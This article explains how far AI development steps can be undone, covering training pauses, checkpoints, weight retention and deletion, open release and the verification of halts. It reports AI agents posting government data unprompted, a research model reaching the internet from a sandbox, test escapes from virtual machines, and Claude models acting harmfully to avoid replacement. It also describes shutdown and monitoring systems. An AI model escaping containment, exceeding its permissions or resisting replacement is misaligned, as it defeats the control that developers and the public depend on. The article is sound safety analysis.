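# How far AI development actions can be undone, from paused training to released weights

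## What it means to undo a step in AI development

The reversibility of an action in AI development is the degree to which the developer can undo it. A company developing an AI model makes many decisions, including whether to start a training run, keep or delete a saved copy, let its own staff use the model, sell access to it, or publish it. Before each step, the company can ask how likely the action is to cause harm, how bad the harm would be, and what the company could undo if the action proved a mistake.

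How easily a step can be undone is a separate question from how much harm it does. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) rates the software tools that AI programs use by how far a user can undo their effects, and notes that an action someone can remedy later may still do serious harm in the meantime. Reversibility matters for deciding how much evidence a developer should have before acting. If a company can easily undo a step, it can try the step and learn from the result.

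### From weights to release

Current AI models are networks of simple processing units, and a model's weights are the strengths of the connections between those units. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes on examples. Anyone with the finished weights, enough computing power and ordinary software can run the model. The weights are also easy to carry. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) reports that those of DeepSeek v3, a Chinese language model, take up about 1.3 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive.

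A training run is the continuous computation that produces or improves the weights. The largest part, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. During the run, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, from which training or use can resume.

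After pre-training, developers refine the model. One of their main methods is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and an algorithm adjusts its weights according to a reward. Training at this stage can have effects outside the data center, because the model may run code, use software tools and, unless the developer prevents it, reach the internet. Running a model to produce output is called inference. Most people encounter inference when they use a finished model, but reinforcement learning also depends on it, since the model has to attempt a task before it can be rewarded.

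Then people start to use the model. Internal deployment is use by the developer's own staff and systems, before or without any public release. API (application programming interface) access lets outsiders use the model over a network while the weights stay on servers that the developer controls. A developer that releases open weights publishes the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, uses the same order, with different safeguards for each stage: contained environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse at scale once outsiders have access. In practice the stages overlap. A company may be selling access to one version of a model while it trains the next from a checkpoint of that version.

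### Stopping, restoring and removing

People who call an action "reversible" may mean that someone can stop it, that someone can restore the earlier state, or that someone can remove the effects that remain in the world after it ends.

If an employee mistakenly posts a confidential sales figure on a public forum, deleting the message stops further disclosure and restores the forum to its earlier state. But the people who read the message still know the figure, and the employee can't change that. Waghmare and Sufi, whose first example is also a deleted public message, class the intended delivery of content to outsiders as the least reversible kind of action, even when the sender can delete the stored copy.

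In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that, in one incident, OpenAI agents (programs built on a model that plan and use tools with little supervision) collected information from the Securities and Exchange Commission's website and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being instructed to. Little harm followed because the information was already public, but if it had been secret, pausing training would not have made it secret again.

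The older definition from automated planning, a branch of computer science, doesn't capture this. As *POLAR* (2026) recounts, an action is reversible under that definition if some later sequence of actions restores the initial state. Whether posting the forum message is reversible therefore depends on what "the state" includes. Deleting the message restores the forum page, but no sequence of actions can restore what readers knew before they saw it.

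How far a software agent's actions can be undone depends on what they changed. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's own context, which the operator can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which the operator can restore only in part. Time and computing already spent cannot be recovered. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, separates the rollback of stored facts, of half-finished workflows and of effects outside the system, such as a payment. Of the three, the rollback of outside effects matters most and is the rarest in the systems surveyed. In the design from *Task-State Governance* (2026), the window where a user requests a rollback marks which completed steps will not be undone, to prevent a "dangerous illusion of complete reversibility".

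Restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo everything a model has done, though it can look that way to the developer. Returning the servers to last month's checkpoint puts them back exactly as they were then, but anything the newer model sent out in the meantime remains outside the developer's systems.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration that apply well to models. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever wants to undo the action must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A saved checkpoint meets only the first condition.

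Restoring an earlier state can also cause damage. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, a colleague added to it, and the researchers then restored the agent's starting copy, which erased the colleague's work. A developer that withdraws a model version after customers have built products on it has a similar problem, and the potential loss grows the longer it waits.

### Four questions for any action

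Four questions put these distinctions to use. A developer can ask them of any proposed step.

1. Who controls all the copies?
2. How long does stopping take?
3. What does restoring the earlier state cost?
4. What remains afterwards?

Control of the copies comes first because the other answers depend on it. A developer that hosts a model can monitor its use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and notes that the developer loses all of them over any copy that someone downloads. Copies here include stolen weights as well as published ones. They arguably also include partial copies made by distillation, in which other developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one and so reproduce some of its abilities without access to its weights.

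A command to stop may take effect instantly, but noticing that there is something to stop takes longer. In August 2026, OpenAI described its new monitoring of training in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its system surfaced worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false, and if they could not, they were to pause the activity. Up to an hour could therefore pass by design, on top of the time the system needed to spot the problem, and an agent that runs code can do a lot in an hour.

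Restoring an earlier state takes computing time and, less obviously, work to make it safe to go on. After a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. The old state remained available throughout, but OpenAI no longer wanted it. The company brought back a restricted form of code execution fairly quickly and then went through the remaining workloads one at a time. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed further changes first.

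What remains after a step is undone is the hardest question to answer in advance, and sometimes it cannot be answered in retrospect either. *Always-On Agents* notes that undoing an agent's side effects requires a record of them, made when the agent acted. Without that record, developers have no list of what to repair, so poor logs make an action less reversible even if nothing else about it changes.

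### Why the answers come in degrees

None of the four questions has a yes-or-no answer. Waghmare and Sufi use five classes, R0 to R4. Reading data, which changes nothing, is R0. R1 covers actions whose prior state the user can restore exactly. R2 allows a limited difference that the user has agreed to accept, much as a refund makes up for a purchase without erasing it. When their classifier has only a tool's own description to go on, it assigns destructive operations inside a closed system to R3, and disclosure to outsiders and anything it does not recognise to R4.

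The class depends as much on the circumstances as on the action. Sufi rated 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and compared them with the pair's own draft list. The two lists agreed on 75 tools, and Sufi's rating was higher on 67. One AI-assisted reviewer can't establish which list is right. The ratings differed because they rested on different assumptions about whether outsiders might have observed the change and who could repair it.

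How far a step in AI development can be undone depends mostly on security and internet access. A developer controls a checkpoint stored on a well-protected server, but if the server is badly protected, someone else may already have copied the file, and the developer may not know. Stopping a reinforcement learning run that has no connection to the outside leaves little to clean up. If the model had a browser and a way to post text, whatever it posted remains after the run stops.

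Reversibility depends partly on conditions that a developer can set in advance. Waghmare and Sufi allow a lower rating for a file edit if the system saves the earlier version and confirms the save before making the edit. If the save fails, the original rating stands. They don't lower the rating for a disclosure, because a backup has no effect on what other people have seen. Like the file backup, a checkpoint saved before a risky run lets a developer restore the earlier version, in this case the model's weights.

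### Openness and reversibility

Writers have mostly discussed whether steps in AI development can be undone as a question of openness. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face examined systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022 and proposed a scale of six levels of access, which many later writers adopted. She argued that greater openness makes audits and outside research easier but makes risks harder to control. The table below uses her examples and adds a last column showing who ends up with the weights.

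| Level of access | Example | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | DeepMind's Gopher | The developer |
| Gradual or staged | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months | Depends on the stage |
| Hosted | Midjourney | The developer |
| Cloud-based or API | OpenAI's GPT-3 at its first release | The developer |
| Downloadable | Meta's OPT-175B | Anyone who has downloaded them |
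| Fully open | BigScience's BLOOM | Anyone, along with the data and code |

The last column shows how the two scales are related. Control weakens gradually down the table, then drops sharply once the weights can be downloaded, because the developer cannot recall open weights.

Openness and reversibility do not always match. Openness describes how many people can reach a system and how much of it they can reach, while reversibility describes what a developer can take back after a particular action. In 2022 Meta put a public demonstration of its language model Galactica online and withdrew it within three days, after critics pointed to risks such as disinformation. Anyone could use the demonstration, but Meta could still switch it off. A download restricted to a small group of approved researchers reaches far fewer people but is harder to take back, because researchers share files with each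 other. Solaiman calls such gating "unreliable as a technical mechanism", though she grants that it still puts up a barrier. Deleting the only checkpoint of a model is also irreversible, even though it gives nobody access to the model.

Keeping a model mostly closed does not guarantee that its developer can control it. Stability AI first hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion itself and planned to release the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared, when, under its plan, the company could still have reversed the release.

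In 2025 Solaiman and a larger group of co-authors added a distinction missing from her scale, between what a developer makes available and what people can actually use. They divide access into resources (chiefly computing power and its cost), technical usability, and utility, meaning how well the model serves the user's purpose, for instance in the user's language. By their estimate, running DeepSeek v3 on one's own hardware in early 2025 took at least $256,000 worth of chips, not counting servers. Anyone could download the model, but few could run it at home, while people with no technical skill could use a closed model through a well-made chat interface.

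Access to a model keeps changing after its weights are released, which affects how far the release can be undone. Chips get cheaper, compression lets a model run on less hardware, and volunteers write software that is easier to use. Solaiman and colleagues note that small models distilled from a sister model of DeepSeek v3 could already run on a personal computer. The number of people able to use a model may grow for years after the developer publishes it, without any further decision by the developer. Access can also shrink a little when a hosting site takes down a set of weights, as Hugging Face did with a model called GPT-4chan. New users then have more trouble finding the weights, but people who downloaded them earlier still have them.

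## Halting a training run and starting it again

Developers can stop and resume a training run more easily than they can undo almost any other step, because large runs are already designed to recover from hardware failures, which interrupt them several times a day. The software that manages a run saves checkpoints at regular intervals and loads the latest one after a failure. Developers can use the same checkpoints to pause a run deliberately and resume it later.

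### What a checkpoint must hold

The weights are enough to run a model, but resuming its training also requires data kept by the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. The optimizer usually keeps two running averages for every weight. They record how strongly and how consistently recent examples have pushed that weight up or down, and the optimizer uses them to set the size of the next adjustment. If training restarts from the weights alone, the optimizer has to rebuild these averages, and the model often gets worse for a while before it improves again. The averages take up twice as much space as the weights. For the largest version of Meta's Llama 3, with 405 billion weights, storing each number in four bytes takes about 1.6 terabytes for the weights and 4.9 terabytes in all.

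A checkpoint also records the run's position in its training data, so that the model doesn't train on some documents twice and miss others. The resumed run still rarely matches exactly what would have happened without the interruption, because thousands of chips add numbers in slightly different orders. Engineers accept the difference because it has no systematic effect on the model's quality.

A reinforcement learning run has more state to save. At any moment the model may be in the middle of thousands of tasks, each with its own files, running programs and half-finished sequence of actions. A developer can save all of this, or save only the weights, the optimizer's averages and the list of tasks, and restart the unfinished attempts from the beginning. The second option is simpler and loses little when tasks are short, but restarting an attempt that has run for a day loses a day's work.

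A checkpoint can't restore anything outside the developer's systems, so it helps to keep a task's environment inside them. OpenAI has trained models on search tasks that use a stored copy of the web, as Prokerala reported in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The stored copy is safer than the live internet, and it makes the run easier to restore because the developer can return everything the model touched to an earlier state.

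### How often to save

When staff plan a halt, they save a checkpoint first and lose only the minutes that saving and restarting take. A sudden failure destroys all the work since the last checkpoint. Saving more often reduces that loss, but in the simplest setup the chips do no training during each save.

John Young worked out the best compromise in 1974 and John Daly refined it in 2006, both for scientific computing. Let C be the time one save takes, M the average time between failures, and T the interval between saves. The run spends a fraction C/T of its time saving. A failure strikes, on average, halfway through an interval and so destroys T/2 of work. Since failures come once every M, the fraction of time lost to them is T/(2M). The total waste is

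C/T + T/(2M)

and it is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at

T = √(2 × C × M).

If a save takes 2 minutes and failures come every 3 hours, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 2 × 180), or about 27 minutes. The run then spends about 7.5 percent of its time saving and another 7.5 percent repeating lost work. Each restart takes time too, but the formula leaves it out because restart time doesn't depend on the interval.

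*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions over 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips. Planned maintenance caused 47 of them, and the other 419 were unexpected, or one every 3.1 hours. Engineers had to intervene substantially only three times, and software handled the rest. Meta still reported more than 90 percent useful training time, which would not have been possible if each save had stopped the chips for two minutes. If a save stops them for only 10 seconds, the best interval between saves falls to about 8 minutes and the wasted time to about 4 percent.

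Larger clusters fail more often. With chips as reliable as Meta's, a cluster of 100,000 would fail about every 30 minutes, and if each save took two minutes, the cluster would waste more than a third of its time. Developers have therefore looked for ways to avoid full restarts. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes runs that continue on the remaining chips while the failed ones recover, with about 93 percent of the time spent on computation. About 4.5 percent of the training steps were repeats, because engineers had gone back to an earlier point to fix a problem with the model. A developer would do something similar after finding that a model had learned something dangerous.

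### OpenAI's halts in 2026

OpenAI stopped parts of its research for safety reasons in July, August and September 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported in August that the company had never before paused development over safety concerns.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| July, after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems | Tool-using inference by frontier models in research clusters | Until each workload met new controls |
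| Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Announced 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | No end date given at the time |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models | 12 days, counting both the first and the last |

None of these halts covered the whole company. In August, smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued. When the two-week pause ended, OpenAI kept a significant number of workloads involving Astra, then an unreleased model, on hold until they met stricter security rules. It moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first. The largest run had to wait for evidence from smaller ones that the model behaved as intended.

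In September, OpenAI stopped a run in which a research model had gained limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to be offline. It then extended the pause to its other most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. During the pause, the company added blocking mechanisms in two independent layers, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

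### How quickly a run stops

Stopping the September run took far longer than it should have. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, as TechSpot reported in *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI's August rules gave staff only half an hour to rule out a false alarm after the most serious alerts. Earlier in September, Axios had reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) that the company aimed to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems.

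OpenAI has since described a central system called Control Room, which tracks research jobs and can cut them off. In OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company put the time from a decision to intervene to the end of model output at no more than 35 seconds. The mechanism, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 explained in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), works through the servers that run the model:

1. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job that has to stop.
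2. When that job next asks for model output, the servers check whether it still has permission.
3. If someone has marked the job as terminated, the servers refuse the request.

OpenAI is working to remove this delay, which occurs because the servers briefly store recent permissions. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests by default. This design also means that a halt doesn't depend on researchers remembering to include a way of stopping each program they write.

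The 35 seconds and the two and a half hours measure different things. The 35 seconds start when a person or an automated monitor decides to stop a job. In September, most of the delay came after the alert, when the automation had failed and the run kept going. If Control Room had worked as described and staff had acted as soon as they saw the alert, the run would have ended about 19 minutes after the model's first attempt instead of nearly three hours after it. Detection, which Control Room doesn't speed up, would have taken most of those 19 minutes.

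Cutting off a model's output stops it from taking further actions, but a program it has already started on an outside computer can keep running. During pre-training, the model learns from stored text and takes no actions, so Control Room matters most for reinforcement learning and evaluation, where a model uses tools.

OpenAI relies mainly on containment at this stage because, it says, it can't yet count on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. It runs each job inside restricted software environments, places these in virtual machines that separate them from the underlying computers, and blocks the whole cluster from the internet. It also has its strongest models look for ways out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports findings from these tests that include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and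 communication between tasks that were meant to be isolated. Finding such gaps in a test is better than finding them in a real run, but the number found is a reason to keep the fast stop as well.

### What a pause costs

The rent on the idle chips gives a rough cost for a pause. For 100,000 chips at 2 dollars per chip per hour, a 12-day pause costs 100,000 × 2 × 24 × 12, or about 58 million dollars. The chip count is within the range that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for leading runs, but the hourly price is only an assumption. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" from its security work in August but gave no sum. The experts whom Forlini cites estimate that the computing used to investigate the July incident cost 4 to 15 million dollars, which is separate from the cost of the pause.

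The 58 million dollars is probably too high an estimate of the cost of idle time, because a developer can use paused chips for other research or to serve customers. Restarting safely may cost more than the pause. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing used for the inference it covers. If half of the 100,000 chips were running monitored inference, the extra computing would cost about 480,000 dollars a day at the same price, and after 120 days it would exceed the cost of the pause.

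A developer can sometimes make up the time lost to a pause by using more chips. If a run with 60 days left stops for 12, finishing on the original date means doing 60 days of work in 48. That takes 25 percent more chips if the work divides perfectly among them, and more in practice. With only 20 days left, the same pause would require two and a half times as many chips, so a pause early in a run is much easier to make up than one near the end. The extra chips usually have to come from the developer's other projects, and any hours that chips sat idle during the pause can't be recovered.

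The larger loss in September may have been the work already done. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model that had reached the internet, and planned a new run with further alignment improvements. If a run like the abandoned one had used 100,000 chips for a month, the lost computing would be worth about 144 million dollars at the same assumed price. A checkpoint lets a developer resume training from a saved point, but it is of little use if the developer no longer wants to continue from there.

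### What a pause leaves in place

While a run is paused, its checkpoints remain on the developer's servers, and whoever controls them can resume training. The company has to decide separately whether to keep the checkpoints. The staff still know the methods that produced the model and can use them in the next run or at another company. By August 2026 several senior people had left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems. Models already deployed remain in use during the pause, and rivals continue their own work.

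Critics of pausing worry most about rivals. In August, OpenAI paused some of its work days after Anthropic had concluded that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* noted that the two companies could end up on different release schedules as both prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities outstripped its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It argued that if one developer stops to put safety measures in place while less careful ones press on, the world may end up less safe. A careful company that falls behind can't easily regain the influence it had as a leader, and restoring a checkpoint won't help it do so.

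This argument is strongest when the pause is long and rivals are close behind. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, replied that pacing development means companies giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a fixed delay. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Losing staff can also make a company lose its lead. If the leading companies slowed down together, none would fall behind the others. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for tools to coordinate a slowdown across companies and countries. Coordination also has risks, since public support for slowing down has already contributed to an antitrust lawsuit against several AI companies.

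A second objection is that people will die during any delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), comparing the development of superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. A very capable AI might prevent many of the deaths from ageing and disease that people alive today otherwise face. When he counts only the interests of existing people, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of his assumptions, though, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

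Someone who gives weight to future generations as well as people alive today will accept a longer delay, because extinction would deprive future generations of everything, while a delay of a few years would do them little harm. Bostrom's argument is about long delays to a transformative technology, so it is only a weak objection to a 12-day pause.

The third objection is that computing power accumulates during a pause, so developers can make a larger jump when training resumes, with less time to notice problems. The effect depends on how long the pause lasts. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) cites a forecast that the computing power available for AI will grow tenfold in two years. At that rate it grows by about 4 percent in 12 days and roughly triples in a year. A short pause by one company therefore adds almost nothing to the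 jump, while a worldwide pause of several years could lead to a large, sudden one unless governments also limited chip production. Better training methods would make the jump larger, since researchers can keep improving them while large runs are paused.

A pause can also achieve nothing if nobody uses the time. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, published after OpenAI held back a new model in September, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford saw momentum for a slowdown but asked what developers should do during one. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, wanted companies to slow deployment while continuing the research needed to understand the risks. Both were reacting to a delayed release, but their point applies to training too, because a developer that stops all work with its most capable models also stops the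 experiments that could show whether it is safe to continue.

### A halt that outsiders can check

In 2026, outsiders depended mostly on OpenAI's own statements to know what it had paused and when. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) appeared on 24 October, about three weeks after the date OpenAI gives for the end of the pause. Relying on a company's own statements may be enough when it halts training voluntarily, but in an agreement between rivals or governments, each side would want proof that the others had stopped.

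Barnett and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out what it would take to verify a halt. They start with the chips, because large runs need many of them and inspectors can count them. They distinguish halting training, halting later refinement such as reinforcement learning, and halting inference, which matters if a dangerous model already exists. They also rate 35 measures by technical readiness. They rate 15 as high, meaning that no technical obstacle remains; 12 as medium, meaning that real-world use would take significant effort; and 8 as low, meaning that not even a working prototype exists.

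| What inspectors need to establish | Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Track shipments from manufacturers | High |
| | Build location tracking into the chips | Low |
| What the chips are doing | Monitor or restrict whole data centers | High |
| | Monitor or restrict use through the chips' own hardware | Low |
| | Monitor or restrict use through software | Low |
| Whether the model has spread | Protect the weights from theft | Medium |
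| | Limit the release of open weights | High |

The ratings are preliminary, and a "high" rating covers only the technology. Governments would still have to agree to let inspectors in. The ratings suggest that a complete halt is easier to check than a partial one. Inspectors can confirm that a data center has shut down, but it is much harder to show that its chips are running only permitted work. OpenAI's pauses were partial, with smaller runs and customer products continuing on some of its chips, so they would have been among the hardest kind for outsiders to verify.

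Barnett and colleagues also want any halt to be reversible once safety is assured. A paused run meets that condition easily. Some of their other measures, such as shutting down chip factories, are harder to reverse because the factories are expensive and fragile.

They consider it relatively straightforward to shut down a dangerous AI system in an emergency if it is running only in data centers. If copies have spread to large numbers of personal computers, it is unclear whether anyone could shut them all down. They list cutting off parts of the electrical grid among the options for further research.

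## Keeping or deleting saved copies of a model

A developer that pauses a training run must decide whether to keep the run's checkpoints. It can delete a saved copy later, but it cannot undo deleting the last one. Keeping a copy is therefore the safer default, but only while the copy is secure. If someone steals it, deleting the developer's own copies does not affect what the thief can do.

### What a kept copy allows

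Apart from resuming a run, most uses of a saved copy need only the weights, the code that describes the network, and the table that converts text into numbers. If a model develops an unwanted behavior during reinforcement learning, the developer can return to the weights saved at the end of pre-training and refine them differently, without repeating pre-training.

Saved copies also help researchers find out when a failure began. Suppose a finished model gives its testers false answers, and the developer saved a copy on each of the training run's 90 days. Researchers can test the copy from the middle of the run, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and keep halving until they find the day. Seven tests are enough, since halving 90 days seven times leaves less than one. The method is reliable only if the behaviour persisted once it appeared, and it is impossible if the developer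 kept only the final copy.

A kept copy also lets a company bring back a model it has withdrawn. The mathematician Olle Häggström recalls in *On model weight preservation* (2025) that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then soon restored it because users protested. OpenAI could do this because it still had the weights. Retirement and deletion are separate steps. In Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a list of its current and former models, "retired" means only that requests to the model fail.

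### What storage costs

A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, takes up 2 terabytes. The full training state, which also includes the optimizer's averages and uses 4 bytes per number, takes up about 12 terabytes. The table assumes that storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month and that the run lasts 90 days.

| What the developer keeps | Size | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
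| Final weights | 2 TB | $40 |
| Final training state | 12 TB | $240 |
| Weights from each day | 180 TB | $3,600 |
| Training state from each day | 1,080 TB | $21,600 |
| Training state from every half hour | 51,840 TB | about $1 million |

Storing the final weights for ten years would cost $4,800. Stanford University's AI Index estimated that training GPT-4 cost about $78 million. Storage cost is a good reason to delete most of the half-hourly checkpoints, but not a finished model. Keeping a model available to users costs much more than storing it, because it requires chips that are ready to process requests.

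### Anthropic's promise to keep weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly or deployed for significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It wanted to make sure that it wasn't "irreversibly closing any doors" and could make past models available again.

The company also listed the downsides of retiring a model. Some users prefer the old one, and researchers lose a point of comparison. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models had taken harmful actions to avoid replacement when testers left them no other recourse. Most speculatively, Anthropic wrote, models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. The case for keeping weights doesn't depend on that last point. The programmer Simon Willison called the welfare argument "bizarre science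 fiction" but still fully supported archiving.

Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights doesn't cover checkpoints from the middle of a training run, or models that the company trained but never used much. It also lasts only as long as the company does. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic arrange for someone else to take over the weights if it closes. The promise is voluntary, so Anthropic could withdraw it, as it did in February 2026 with its commitment to pause training.

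Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company interviewed the model about its retirement and kept it available to paying subscribers, and to API users on request. Anthropic guarantees that it will store all its released models, but it has promised continued access to only some of them.

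Some critics think storage isn't enough. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Fiora Starlight, 2026), an essay written for the research group Anima Labs, presents evidence that many older Claude models express a strong aversion to being retired. Storing the weights doesn't answer this objection, since nobody can talk to a model in storage. But the evidence is hard to interpret because a model's answers depend heavily on who asks and how, a problem Anthropic acknowledges with its own interviews.

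### When the stored model is dangerous

Häggström makes the opposite objection. He grants that there is a considerable case for keeping old weights, but thinks Anthropic should not have promised to keep all of them. Developers often discover what a model can do only months after release. He imagines Anthropic discovering, some time after deploying a model, that the model is extremely capable at building biological weapons, hacking or improving itself. Anthropic would have to shut the model down quickly. If it then kept the weights, an outsider might steal them, or the model itself or another AI might copy them out. He argues that keeping them would be reckless if the danger were severe enough.

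A reader of Häggström's essay replied that the company could move the weights to a high-security facility with no network connection. Researchers there could study why the model had become dangerous, and the company could set a date for permanent deletion. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still hold samples of the smallpox virus for research. Häggström accepts that offline storage may sometimes make sense, but doesn't want an earlier promise to bias the decision.

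Storing weights offline is difficult if researchers still need to use them. To study the model, they have to load all 2 terabytes onto a cluster of chips, which also has to be isolated. Staff with access to the cluster might copy the weights, and the company might never find out because the original file would still be there.

Whether to delete depends mainly on whether someone has already taken a copy, how likely a theft from the offline facility would be, and how much researchers can still learn from the weights. If someone has already taken a copy, deletion won't reduce the danger, and it will deprive the developer of the best means of testing defences against the model.

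A developer can decide whether to keep a saved copy by comparing the value of another year's study with the expected harm of another year's storage. Suppose a theft would cause 100 billion dollars of damage. If the chance of a theft is 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected harm is 10 million dollars a year, and the research would have to be worth more than that to justify keeping the copy. If the chance is 1 in a million, the threshold falls to 100,000 dollars. These figures are invented, but they show that the decision can depend on a probability nobody can measure well. The value of further study will probably fall below the expected harm eventually, which is a good argument for setting an expiry date.

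Häggström is right that the promise to keep saved copies needs an exception for models that turn out to be dangerous, which the published commitment lacks. But his scenario doesn't require immediate deletion, because shutting the model down and removing it from every networked machine addresses the urgent danger. The company can then keep one isolated copy and decide what to do with it when it has had more time and information.

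### Undoing a deletion

A developer that has deleted a model can train another one if it still has the data, code and training settings. The new model should have similar abilities, but it is unlikely to be identical, because the randomness in training is hard to reproduce exactly. Retraining can therefore replace a product, but not the evidence researchers would need to explain the deleted model's odd behaviour.

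Retraining a leading model is expensive. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025), a law review article, cites an estimate of about $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, more than twice the figure for GPT-4. The cost of reaching a given level of ability falls as training methods improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates that the computing needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model cost $100 million to train, all of it spent on computing, and computing prices stayed constant, matching it two years later would cost about $11 million at the slow rate and about $28,000 at the fast rate. The range is too wide for planning, but even the slow rate greatly reduces the cost within a few years.

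The case for deleting a dangerous model weakens each year, as it becomes cheaper for the developer or a rival to make an equivalent. Deletion still removes the easiest way to obtain the model, and the delay may be worth having if others need time to prepare defences. A developer that wants a longer delay would also have to delete the training recipe, though its staff would still know what they learned from making the model.

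### Proving that no copy remains

Deleting every copy is hard even for an honest developer. During training, many groups of chips hold the weights at once. Besides the checkpoints, there may be copies in backups and on cloud partners' servers. If the developer encrypts every stored copy with the same key, however, it can make them all unreadable by destroying the key, provided nobody has saved the key or an unencrypted copy elsewhere.

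Convincing outsiders that no copy remains is much harder, because a company can produce nothing that rules out a copy on a hidden drive. Barnett calls verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem" and doubts that a state that had deleted every copy could prove it to rivals. Secure hardware and tamper-proof logs would help only in part, because an attacker might recover the weights from physical traces of the chips' activity, such as their power use. The developer would be best placed to do this, since it controls the building.

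Most proposals for checking AI agreements are poorly suited to finding a stored copy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check rules on large-scale computing, meaning thousands of chips running for months. Three of them monitor the chips or their connections, but a copy in storage uses no chips, so inspectors would have to rely on the other three: whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work. These work best against large conspiracies, where more people can talk, but hiding a drive takes only one person.

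Inspectors might instead watch for someone using the copy. Running a model takes far less hardware than training it, perhaps a few chips compared with 10,000 or 100,000, so they would have to monitor small clusters as well as large data centers. Barnett concludes that governments would need far fewer resources to prevent the training of a catastrophically dangerous model than to contain it afterwards.

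### Deletion ordered by law

In the United States, a company that unlawfully used data to train a model may have to delete the model. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, after disgorgement, an older remedy that makes wrongdoers give up their profits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, first used it in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had harvested the personal data of Facebook users. The firm had to delete the data and any algorithms that originated from it "in whole or in part". Later orders have used similar wording.

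| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | Misled users of its photo app about face recognition and about deleting their photos | The photos of users who had closed their accounts, and models built from users' photos |
| WW International, formerly Weight Watchers (2022) | Collected children's data without proper consent | The data and models built from it |
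| Ring (2023) | Mishandled customers' video recordings | The recordings, and models built from them unless deletion was technically infeasible |
| Rite Aid (2024) | Used face recognition that misidentified customers as criminals | The images and any algorithms developed from them |

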